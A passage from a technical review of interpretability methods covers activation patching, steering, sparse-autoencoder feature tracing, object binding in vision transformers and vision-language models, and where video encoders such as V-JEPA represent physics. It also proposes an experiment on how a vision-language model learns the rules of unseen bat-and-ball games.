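Activation patching changes one fact and keeps the rest the same. Suppose two clips of the bat-and-ball game each have two frames, and both end with the ball at (116, 8), moving right at 8 pixels per frame. In the "clean" clip the ball came from (108, 14), so it is rising and, as before, will cross the bat's line at height 10. In the "corrupted" clip it came from (108, 2), so it is falling and will cross at height 26. The bat covers heights 11 to 25, so it has to move up for the first ball and down for the second.

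The measurement is the network's output score for "up" minus its output score for "down". Say this is 4 for the clean clip and −4 for the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted clip again, but at one layer overwrites the activations of some tokens with those saved from the clean clip. If the result is now 2, then

$$\text{recovered effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.75$$

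Copying the activations closed three quarters of the gap. Games suit this method well because two clips of the same size and length produce the same number of tokens, so each token in one clip has a counterpart in the other. Changing a text often changes its number of tokens, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had to leave out every comparison where this happened.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layer. An informative test copies the activations of only a few tokens. If the researcher copied those of every token, the later layers would receive only clean activations, and the effect would be 1 at almost any depth.

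If the network receives the frames as separate images, the effect at the tokens that cover the ball in the second frame should start at 0, because the second frames are identical. It should rise when attention brings in the ball's earlier position and fall once other tokens have received the result. Such a peak suggests that the network has combined the two positions into a direction at about that depth.

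At the last token of the prompt, where the network produces its answer, the curve is more likely to rise and then stay high. A plateau from layer 20 would suggest that the direction, or a move based on it, had reached that token by layer 20. The later layers need not compute anything about balls, since the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote to it.

Activations at a late plateau may encode only the chosen move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model on 100 pairs of game boards with different best moves. When activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 were copied from one board to the other, the model chose the copied board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The paper concludes that the late layers turn the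 board into a move. Patching those layers doesn't show where the model worked out what the board implied.

If no single layer has an effect when patched, the network may not have used the direction, the researcher may have patched the wrong tokens, or the information may be in several places at once. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers moved either the agent or its goal and patched the model's activations one layer at a time. None of the 456 runs changed the chosen action, but patching all the layers together always did. Probes could read the agent's situation, so the researchers suggest that the information was spread across layers.

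Copying in both directions helps to uncover such cases. Suppose that two groups of activations carry the ball's direction:

| How the network uses the two groups | Clean activations copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted activations copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either group is enough | Each group alone restores the move | Neither group alone breaks it |
| It needs both | Neither group alone restores the move | Each group alone breaks it |

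The recovery formula uses the middle column, so it can miss both groups when the network needs both. The reverse test misses both when one is a spare copy of the other. With more than two groups, the experimenter also has to patch combinations of them.

A patch that only damages the network can produce a false positive. If it leaves "up" and "down" equally likely, the score is 0 and the formula gives the patch an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two output scores separately, since a real effect should raise the score for "up" as well as lower the score for "down". Patching in activations from an unrelated clip is another good check, because they should do about as much damage without carrying the right direction.

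The shape of a curve also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise to a landmark's name with replacing it by another landmark. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that don't occur in normal use. Patching several neighbouring layers at once also gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. It is therefore better to use a second clip with a valid ball than to blur the ball, and to patch single layers before groups.

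### Steering: can someone set the fact by hand?

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, with a strength α:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

For vertical speed, v could be the average activations for falling balls minus the average for rising ones. If the network uses v to represent speed, raising α should move the bat further down the screen, by an amount the game's laws predict. This would be a stronger result than switching between two recorded clips, because the researcher can set speeds that neither clip contained.

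The Othello network passed a test of this kind. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that researchers altered its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the information the probe had detected. It still may not keep a complete and accurate board, since Vafa's Othello networks often failed to distinguish between different boards that allowed the same moves.

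Conversely, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* found information that could be read from a model's middle layers but that the model apparently didn't use there to choose a move. A direction in those layers indicated whose turn it was. Steering along it didn't change the model's moves, while steering along random directions of the same size disrupted them.

A large α can make any network produce nonsense, so the effect needs to be compared with that of random directions of equal size. Even a successful test shows only that changing these activations can produce the behaviour, and the network may normally produce it in another way.

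### Feature tracing: what are the steps?

The methods so far begin with a variable that the researcher already has in mind. Feature tracing begins with the activations. A second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$h_\ell \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

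Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature, give it a name such as "ball near wall", and trace which earlier features raise or lower its activation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a language model writing a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the end of the first line, and they shaped the second line. A comparable result in a game would be a feature for the crossing point that becomes active while the ball is still far from the bat.

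A name is only a guess about what a feature does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, accepts a feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect when researchers inject it and when the robot carries out the whole task. The dictionary is also an approximation of one particular network. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced features through transcoders, simplified stand-ins for a network's MLPs, and then edited facts in the network. The transcoders became much less accurate as edits accumulated, so the researchers made only one edit per copy of the model. A traced path can therefore describe the stand-in neatly but fit the real network badly.

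### What "located" means

A patching peak at layer 12 does not necessarily mean that layer 12's weights store the rule about bouncing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how much restoring activations around a layer brought back the right answer, then rewrote a single layer's weights to make the model give a false answer instead.

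If the weights at the peak stored the fact, edits there should have worked best, but the restoring effect of patching barely predicted whether an edit succeeded. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoring effect raised this only to 94.8%.

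Part of the reason may be that nearly all the edits worked. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the patching results to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, and the patching results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that changing one layer can override what the others contribute. Patching finds where activations carry information during a run, while editing finds weights that can change the answer. So for a game, a peak at layer 12 is good evidence about how the network processed those clips, but weak evidence that layer 12 learned the rule or that changing that layer would remove the rule.

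Later work supports the warning but finds some use for localisation. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that editing the parts chosen by methods based only on the final answer often works no better than training the whole network. They got better results by editing the stage that retrieves the fact, which for facts about athletes they identified as the layers where a probe's accuracy rose quickly. Those edits held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the network to give the old answer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the patching site but did not match it exactly, so they chose layers by testing edits directly.

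The layer that patching identifies can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. Knowledge of rules may be even more spread out. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effects for formulas and descriptions in layers 2 to 4, and for particular instances of the same rules in layers 13 to 15. A network could therefore depend on different layers to state that "balls bounce off walls" and to predict an actual bounce, and an experiment has to test the prediction.

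### An experiment on unseen games

Searches of preprints posted since October 2025 found no study that combines these methods to locate newly learned rules in a vision-language model playing unseen games. An older study, or one published elsewhere, may exist.

The closest studies each address only part of this question. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that match a game's hidden rule, which decides the bucket each shape belongs in, but it used a small network trained on that game. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gave a frozen language model records of unfamiliar mechanisms and read information about those mechanisms from its last layer, but the records were text. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) examined a vision-language model's activations for real game frames,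 but it compared prompts and did not test what the model had learned about the rules.

A full experiment could use an open-weight model such as Qwen3-VL, since the experimenter needs access to its activations. A program would generate hundreds of bat-and-ball games. In half, the ball would bounce off the top and bottom walls, and in the rest it would pass through one and come back at the other. Colours, shapes, backgrounds and ball speeds would vary independently of that rule, so nothing in a still picture would reveal the rule.

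The model's weights stay fixed. Before play, it sees only a short test clip and chooses "up" or "down". After play, it sees the same clip, preceded by screenshots and actions from its own earlier turns in that game. The bat waits in the middle of the 160-pixel court. The right move depends on the rule and on which wall the ball is approaching:

| Rule in the earlier turns | Ball rising towards the top wall | Ball falling towards the bottom wall |
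|---|---|---|
| Ball bounces | Up (crosses at 10) | Down (crosses at 150) |
| Ball passes through | Down (crosses at 150) | Up (crosses at 10) |
| Scrambled: either, at random | No right answer | No right answer |

The scrambled games have the same pictures, controls and length of play, but the program picks one of the two outcomes at random at each wall contact. Any change in activations that also appears after scrambled play comes from the longer prompt or from familiarity with the pictures, not from learning the rule. The scrambled games can also serve as a control task for the probes if the experimenter arbitrarily labels each game "bounces" or "passes through".

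The wording of the prompt has to stay the same throughout. In the brain-alignment study, when one model was given one action-oriented prompt, an average shared by all the game levels made up 98.4% of the strength of its activations, leaving little to distinguish one level from another.

The first step is to test the model's behaviour. If the model still answers "up" after watching twenty balls pass through the top wall, there is no learned rule to locate. This could easily happen with a small model, given how badly small models did on PlayerBench. Patching should use only pairs of clips that the model gets right without any intervention, as the study with 456 runs did.

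Probes would then decode the ball's position, its velocity and the wall rule at every layer, before and after play. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* is a good model for separating training data from test data. It trained probes on twelve families of mechanisms and tested them on six others, reshuffling the names of actions and states for each family. Here, the test games should have pictures and speeds that were not in the probes' training data. Before play, a probe for the wall rule should do no better than chance. If it does better, the pictures contain clues to the rule.

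The table also lets a researcher separate the rule from the move. The researcher can copy activations from a run in which the ball passes through walls and is rising into a run in which the ball bounces and is falling. The right move in both runs is "down". If the copied activations carry the move, the answer stays "down". If they carry the rule, the answer should change to "up", because under that rule the falling ball passes through the bottom wall and reappears at the top. Late layers will probably carry the move. If copying activations from an earlier layer changes the answer to "up", that would be much better evidence of a reusable rule, especially if activations from scrambled games don't have the same effect.

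Ablation could then test whether the model needs those activations, and steering could test whether it will follow a rule that its own play contradicts. Features are worth tracing only after a patch has worked, because until then there is no known effect to explain.

The last stage uses different games, with the layers, tokens and probes fixed in advance. For example, a game in which a spaceship leaves one side of the screen and returns on the other has the same wall rule but different pictures and controls. If the patch works there too, the model represents something more general than where to put a bat. Games that weren't designed for the experiment would be a harder test. Onoda and colleagues plan to release their labels of the mechanics in ARC-AGI-3, which would let an experimenter check the same layers on rules unrelated to balls or walls. Newer models may by then have been trained on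 the public games, so the experimenter should use a model whose training ended before ARC-AGI-3 came out.

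## How do networks turn pixels into objects?

A network can represent that something on the screen is rising without representing that the rising thing is the ball. The problem of keeping track of which features belong together is called the binding problem. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) explains it with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. If a network had only one activation each for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", both pictures would turn on all four, so those activations could not distinguish the pictures.

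A vision transformer gives each image patch its own vector, which keeps a colour and a shape from the same place together. But most objects cover several patches, and one patch can contain parts of two objects, so the network still has to determine which patches belong together. Some researchers build a grouping mechanism into the network. Others train a network without one on many images and check whether it has learned to group patches anyway.

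### Slots that compete for features

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave a network a small set of vectors called slots, each of which can hold one object. A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors $x_i$ that include information about position. The slots $s_j$ start as random vectors. The network then scores how well each feature matches each slot and converts the scores into shares:

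$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here k and q are trained matrices that give both vectors the same length D, and the sum runs over the slots. Each feature's weights therefore add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot's share of a feature can grow only if another's shrinks. In ordinary attention, the sum runs over the features instead, so two slots could both have all their weight on the bat and none on the ball.

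Each slot then receives an average of the features, weighted by its shares:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}}$$

where v is another trained matrix. A small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the slot's old contents, and the whole procedure runs three times.

A small example has two slots and two features, one from a ball and one from a bat. The slots are random at first, so each feature's scores with them differ only slightly. The ball might score 1 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2, while the bat scores 0 and 0.5. The softmax then assigns 73% of the ball and 38% of the bat to slot 1, and the rest to slot 2. After averaging, slot 1's update is 66% ball and slot 2's is 70% bat. Each slot has moved towards the object it already matched slightly better, so the next scores will be further apart. If the ball then scores 3 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2, slot 1 gets 95% of it.

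Locatello and colleagues trained the network without labelled objects by having it redraw each image. A decoder draws each slot separately, along with a mask that sets how much the slot contributes to each pixel, and training reduces the difference between the combined drawing and the original. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, the agreement between the resulting groups of pixels and the true objects was 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, where 100 is perfect. The last score leaves out one outlying run, and all three ignore the background. When an ordinary small network replaced Slot Attention, the scores fell to 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. Both versions learned by redrawing images, so the difference came from Slot Attention, which makes the slots compete.

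Any slot can hold any object, which suits unfamiliar games because nobody has to assign slots to particular kinds of object, such as balls, in advance. But a slot could hold the ball in one frame and the bat in the next. Later video systems such as SAVi and SAVi++ keep slots consistent over time by predicting motion or depth, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

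Slot Attention has had more trouble with realistic images. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing versions as too sensitive to low-level features and as having too little information about what things are. *QASA* (2026) describes one remedy, DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels.

Training a network to redraw pixels also does little to make it represent very small objects, because leaving out something like the tiny ball in Pong barely increases the error. Delfosse and colleagues report F1 scores for two other networks designed to discover objects in Atari frames. SPACE scored 10.7% in Pong and 0.4% in Ms. Pac-Man, while SPOC scored 87.4% and 90.5%. Such networks can evidently discover small objects, although it is difficult.

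### Learning a game in 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a system from the company Verses that discovers objects from raw pixels while it learns to play. It isn't a neural network. It consists of four sets of simple statistical models that grow during play:

- One set groups pixels into objects. Each pixel is five numbers (three for colour and two for position), and each object has an average position, an average colour, and a width and height.
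- Another sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the system learns about one coin applies to the next.
- A third contains simple patterns of motion, such as "ball in free flight", which all objects share.
- The last set predicts which pattern an object will follow next, and what reward will result, from the object's own state, the nearest other object and the player's action.

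In the bat-and-ball game, upward and downward flight could be two motion patterns, and the last set would learn that the ball switches from one to the other near the top wall.

When an observation fits none of the existing models well enough, AXIOM adds a new one. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge models of separate interactions, which lets it generalise. For example, if the player has lost a point each time the ball hit the bottom edge, a merged model can predict the same loss at places between those where the ball has already hit. Generalising in this way is close to the standard that Onoda and colleagues set for learning a mechanic. To choose actions, AXIOM simulates possible futures and favours those predicted to bring reward or new information about how objects interact.

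AXIOM's developers tested it on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten new games they made themselves (not the GameWorld browser games mentioned earlier), with 10,000 steps of play per game and ten runs each. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural-network agents that need relatively little practice. The table gives the average total reward.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
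| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

According to the paper's text, AXIOM matches or beats the other two agents in every game, but in these figures it trails both in Cross and Drive. Its lead in Impact is also smaller than the variation between runs. Even so, its results in Gold and Hunt are striking for so little practice. They depended on merging, without which AXIOM's reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

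Like EMPA, AXIOM benefits from assumptions that fit the games. AXIOM gives each object a single average colour, which works in Gameworld 10k because every object there is one colour. A character with a red hat and blue trousers might well become two objects. AXIOM also assumes that motion consists of simple linear pieces and that an object interacts mainly with its nearest neighbour. When the developers set by hand how close objects must be to interact, the reward rose from −68 to −18 in Cross and from −49 to −22 in Drive, but they had to tune that distance for each game. They acknowledge that they engineered the core assumptions rather than having the system discover them.

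Halfway through some runs, the developers changed the objects' shapes or colours. New shapes did little harm to AXIOM's performance, but new colours lowered it for a while because AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. When the developers let AXIOM identify objects by shape alone, it recovered without relearning.

### Do ordinary networks learn to group patches?

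Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested networks with no slots at all. They took the vectors x and y of two patches in a photograph and trained a probe to estimate the probability that both patches belong to the same object:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pick out a small part of each vector, and the quadratic probe multiplies the two parts. A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the scores, so it can't check whether two patches match. The quadratic probe did clearly better, which makes sense because attention also compares patches by multiplying their vectors.

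The two patches in a pair usually come from different objects, so a probe that always output "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table compares four large networks with that baseline.

| Network | What it trained to do | Best probe accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match altered views of the same image | 90.2% | 78% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object in a photograph | 84.2% | 39% |
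| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 65% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 13% |

MAE is a useful control because it is also a large vision transformer and Li and colleagues gave it the same patches. If the probe had learned the grouping by itself, MAE should have scored nearly as well as DINOv2. MAE's weak result also fits what Locatello and colleagues found when they removed their slots, which is that training a network to reconstruct images is not enough to make it represent objects.

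To see how grouping changes with depth, the researchers made an image with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. DINOv2's early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, its middle layers separated the individual objects, and its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. Position also became harder to read in the later layers. This is only one image, but it suggests that reading only the last layer could miss individual objects that the network had separated earlier.

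Li and colleagues also disrupted the signal at layer 18 of DINOv2. They used the probe to isolate the part of each vector that carries binding information, then shuffled those parts among the patches. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% when the task was to label regions by class, and from 35.1% to 28.2% when it was to separate individual objects. Shuffling also raised DINOv2's training error. Giving every patch its object's average binding vector instead raised the overlap for individual objects from 35.1% to 37.0%.

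These results suggest that the signal is useful, but the researchers say they have not shown that binding improves performance. They assumed the probe cleanly separates binding from other features. If it doesn't, the shuffle also moved information about colour or texture to the wrong patches.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal weakens with distance. For two patches of the same object that are d patches apart, the probe's estimated probability roughly follows

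$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 patches on one set of photographs, so the part that depends on distance shrinks by 63% every 5.5 patches. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, but it means the probe can be accurate on average and still fail on large objects. It linked patches of the same object correctly 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more.

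The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A simple measure of patch similarity showed only about half that gap. Space Invaders, with its rows of identical aliens, would be a hard test of such a network.

### Where a vision-language model keeps an object

A vision-language model does most of its image processing after the vision encoder, in the language model. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Neo, Ong and colleagues looked for information about objects in the language model of LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP as its encoder and represents an image as 576 tokens. They chose photographs with few objects and one small target, and kept only those in which LLaVA failed to identify the target once noise covered it. This ruled out photographs in which the model could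 guess the object from its surroundings.

The researchers then replaced selected tokens with an average token and asked the model to describe the image, to confirm that the object was there, or to answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows how many answers that had been correct became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
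| Those over the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Those over the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those with the most influence on the answer, by a standard estimate | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Object information is therefore concentrated around the object's place in the image, but it also spreads into neighbouring tokens, since replacing only the tokens over the object left most answers correct. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on three models. Both naming and locating an object depended on the tokens that overlapped it, and removing those tokens hurt locating more than naming.

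Neo and colleagues also blocked the model's answer position from reading the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal. Performance was still 67% of normal when every layer was blocked, so some information must reach the answer by another route.

In later layers, some tokens over an object came to resemble the object's name. When Neo and colleagues converted each token directly into the nearest word, the word named the right class for 23.7% of tokens over an object in LLaVA's best layer, but for only 6.5% in a small Qwen2-VL model. An invented creature in a new game has no established name, so this method could miss it even if the model represents it well.

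Assouel and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL keeps a red square separate from a blue circle by tagging each object with its position. They gave the model an image and an unfinished caption, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". At the last word of the prompt, information about the missing object's position peaked at around layer 19, and information about its colour and shape peaked later, in layers 23 to 27. The model seems to locate the missing object first and then retrieve its colour and shape.

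To test this, the researchers made a second image with the two objects swapped. For example, the blue circle missing from the caption might be on the right in the original and on the left in the second image. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads from the second image's run into the original run. If a head carries the position "left", the model should now describe the object on the left of the original image and answer "red", even though the caption has already mentioned the red square. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. Another experiment, which changed the missing object but kept the positions the same, identified heads in layers 21 to 27 that retrieve the object's features.

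The researchers could also move the tags directly. An attention head finds relevant tokens by matching a query against each token's key, a vector computed from that token. Assouel and colleagues used images with four objects and calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, A and B:

$$D_{A \to B} = \text{average of } (\text{key at } B - \text{key at } A)$$

They added this difference to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for one object's colour, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. Moving the tag changed the answer predictably, so the model was using it.

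The tags were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. With sixteen objects in a grid, the model identified the missing one 79% of the time when the objects were distinct and 59% of the time when they shared features. Replacing the activations at layer 18 with averages from the easier images raised the 59% to 70%, so weak tags explain about half of the gap.

These were all still images. In a game, the ball moves from frame to frame, so a tag based on position can bind the ball's features within one frame but can't show that it is the same ball in the next.

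### Objects in networks trained to play

Researchers need to know where a game's objects are to test whether a network represents them. In Atari games, they can get the positions from the console's memory. To find the right bytes, Delfosse and colleagues used colour to track objects during play and checked which bytes changed with each object's position. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched what changed on the screen. Some games need further decoding. Kangaroo, for example, stores the player's height as a category instead of a coordinate.

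OCAtari can read object positions from the game's memory about 50 times faster than it can find them by colour, but the memory also includes objects that are blinking or hidden behind something else. A probe trained on those positions could therefore get a low score for failing to find an object that isn't in the picture. Colour tracking is safer for testing what a network extracts from a single frame, while positions from the game's memory are better for testing whether the network remembers a hidden object.

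Anand and colleagues had already used memory in this way in 2019 to probe Atari representations. Their labels, called AtariARI, covered 22 games, and Delfosse and colleagues judged that the labels for 16 of those included all the information needed to play. OCAtari now covers more than 40 games.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from the network's activations instead of a list of objects. They studied a network trained to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs towards a coin at the end of the level. They estimated how much activations in a hidden layer contributed to the network's prediction of success, and reduced those activations to a small number of patterns. Some of the patterns respond to particular objects in the game, and the researchers could see which objects raised or lowered the network's prediction of success.

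But a network can detect a coin without pursuing it. In later experiments on CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Finding an object detector in a network is therefore weak evidence of how the object affects the network's decisions.

Another approach is to give a network information about objects and see whether it plays better. In 2017, Lake and colleagues proposed the Atari game Frostbite as a challenge because players must plan several steps ahead while collecting some objects and avoiding others. In 2020, Davidson and Lake, in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave hand-designed object features to Rainbow, a refinement of DQN. Its performance on Frostbite improved substantially, much as Claude played Pong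 better with a list of coordinates. This suggests Rainbow had not extracted equally useful information from the pixels. But the researchers needed to know the game to design these features, so the same method can't be used for an unseen game.

### Objects in a game the network has never seen

Most of this evidence comes from familiar images. Li, Singal and Neo tested networks on photographs of everyday scenes, Assouel used coloured shapes, and Hilton's network had trained on the game it was tested on. AXIOM had not seen its objects before play, but they were plain shapes that fit the model's assumptions.

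The same-object probe would also need larger game frames. Li and colleagues used images of 518 by 518 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14. If a Pong frame were scaled to that size, the ball would measure about 6 by 10 pixels, which is smaller than one patch. The probe compares pairs of patches, and the ball may not occupy a second one, so the probe can't test whether the network has bound the ball's features together.

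A still picture may not show what the objects are. A block in a wall can look exactly like its neighbours until the player pushes it and it slides away. A network that groups patches by appearance would reasonably treat the block as part of the wall before the push. If the network has learned from the game, it should treat the block as separate afterwards, even when the block is back in place.

An experimenter could test this by showing a vision-language model the same picture before and after the push and applying a same-object probe to the block and the wall. If the harness sends each screenshot as a separate image, the vision encoder's activations will be identical both times, because its weights are fixed and it doesn't receive earlier frames. Any new grouping would have to appear in the language model, which can combine the picture with the record of the push.

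## At which layers does information about motion and physics appear?

After a network has grouped the image patches that show a ball, it still has to work out how the ball is moving and what can happen to it next. Most of the evidence about where networks do this comes from video encoders, which turn a clip into activations for other programs to use. These encoders learned from ordinary video instead of games, but researchers can show them clips with known motion and examine the activations at every layer.

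### Surprise at impossible videos

Developmental psychologists show babies two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and compare how long the babies look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. V-JEPA's encoder turns video into vectors. In training, the researchers hide parts of each video, and a predictor estimates the encoder's vectors for the hidden parts rather than their pixels.

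At test time, V-JEPA receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the vectors for the frames that follow. Its surprise is the distance between this prediction and the vectors that the encoder produces from the real frames:

$$\text{surprise} = \lVert\, p(f(\text{frames so far})) - f'(\text{frames that follow}) \,\rVert_1$$

Here f is the encoder, f′ is a slowly updated copy of it, p is the predictor, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, surprise should be higher than if the ball is still there. V-JEPA gets a pair of clips right when surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

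V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which learned to fill in hidden pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did only slightly better, though newer models have since overtaken them. These two models had to answer in words which clip was impossible, so their low scores may partly reflect that format. V-JEPA's scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave each model its best result on each property.

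Garrido and colleagues broke the results down by property for a smaller V-JEPA, which they trained five times and compared with 20 untrained copies.

| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
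| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Colour constancy, solidity, collision | GRASP | no significant gain | |
| Gravity, solidity | InfLevel | no significant gain | |

The failures matter for games because solidity and collision make a ball bounce off a wall or a bat. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the failures occur because a low frame rate hides the details of contact and because collisions were rare in the training videos.

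A network's surprise can also be high when it has not detected a broken physical law. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only with the hole.

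Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, had a higher average prediction error when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, both over the hole and on the platform. The result over the hole looked like knowledge that unsupported things fall, but the result on the platform meant that an ordinary landing produced more error than a sphere passing through solid matter. A single cut-off for calling a clip impossible, which the researchers set on separate scenes, was right 80.7% of the time over the hole and 27.1% of the time on the platform. A sudden stop may simply be harder to predict than continued motion. A bounce is also a sudden change, so high prediction error when a ball bounces would be weak evidence that a network treats bouncing as a violation of physics.

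*PhysForce* (2026) is more favourable to V-JEPA's prediction error and uses it as a reward for training an interactive video generator. It counts the error only in regions where something relevant changes, and it filters out static and degraded clips. Both steps improved measured physical accuracy. The two results are compatible, since a reward can help on average while ranking some events wrongly. Showing that the error tracks a particular physical law would require a test like Hristov's.

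### A jump at one third of the depth

Surprise is computed from the network's output, so it doesn't show which layers contributed to it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the largest VideoMAE-v2. At each layer, they averaged the patch vectors for each clip, then trained a linear probe on these averages to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones.

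In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers and jumped to about 85–95% roughly one third of the way through the encoder (around layer 8 in the 24-layer version). Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. The jump came at the same depth whether an object vanished, changed shape or reversed its path. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but its smaller versions did not reliably show one.

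Only some tasks show the jump at that depth. A probe for detecting shuffled frames showed it, but probes for counting objects, naming the subject of a photograph and classifying everyday actions did not. The zone may therefore be where the network puts events in order across a whole clip. Any judgement about physics needs this ordering, but the ordering is not itself a law of physics.

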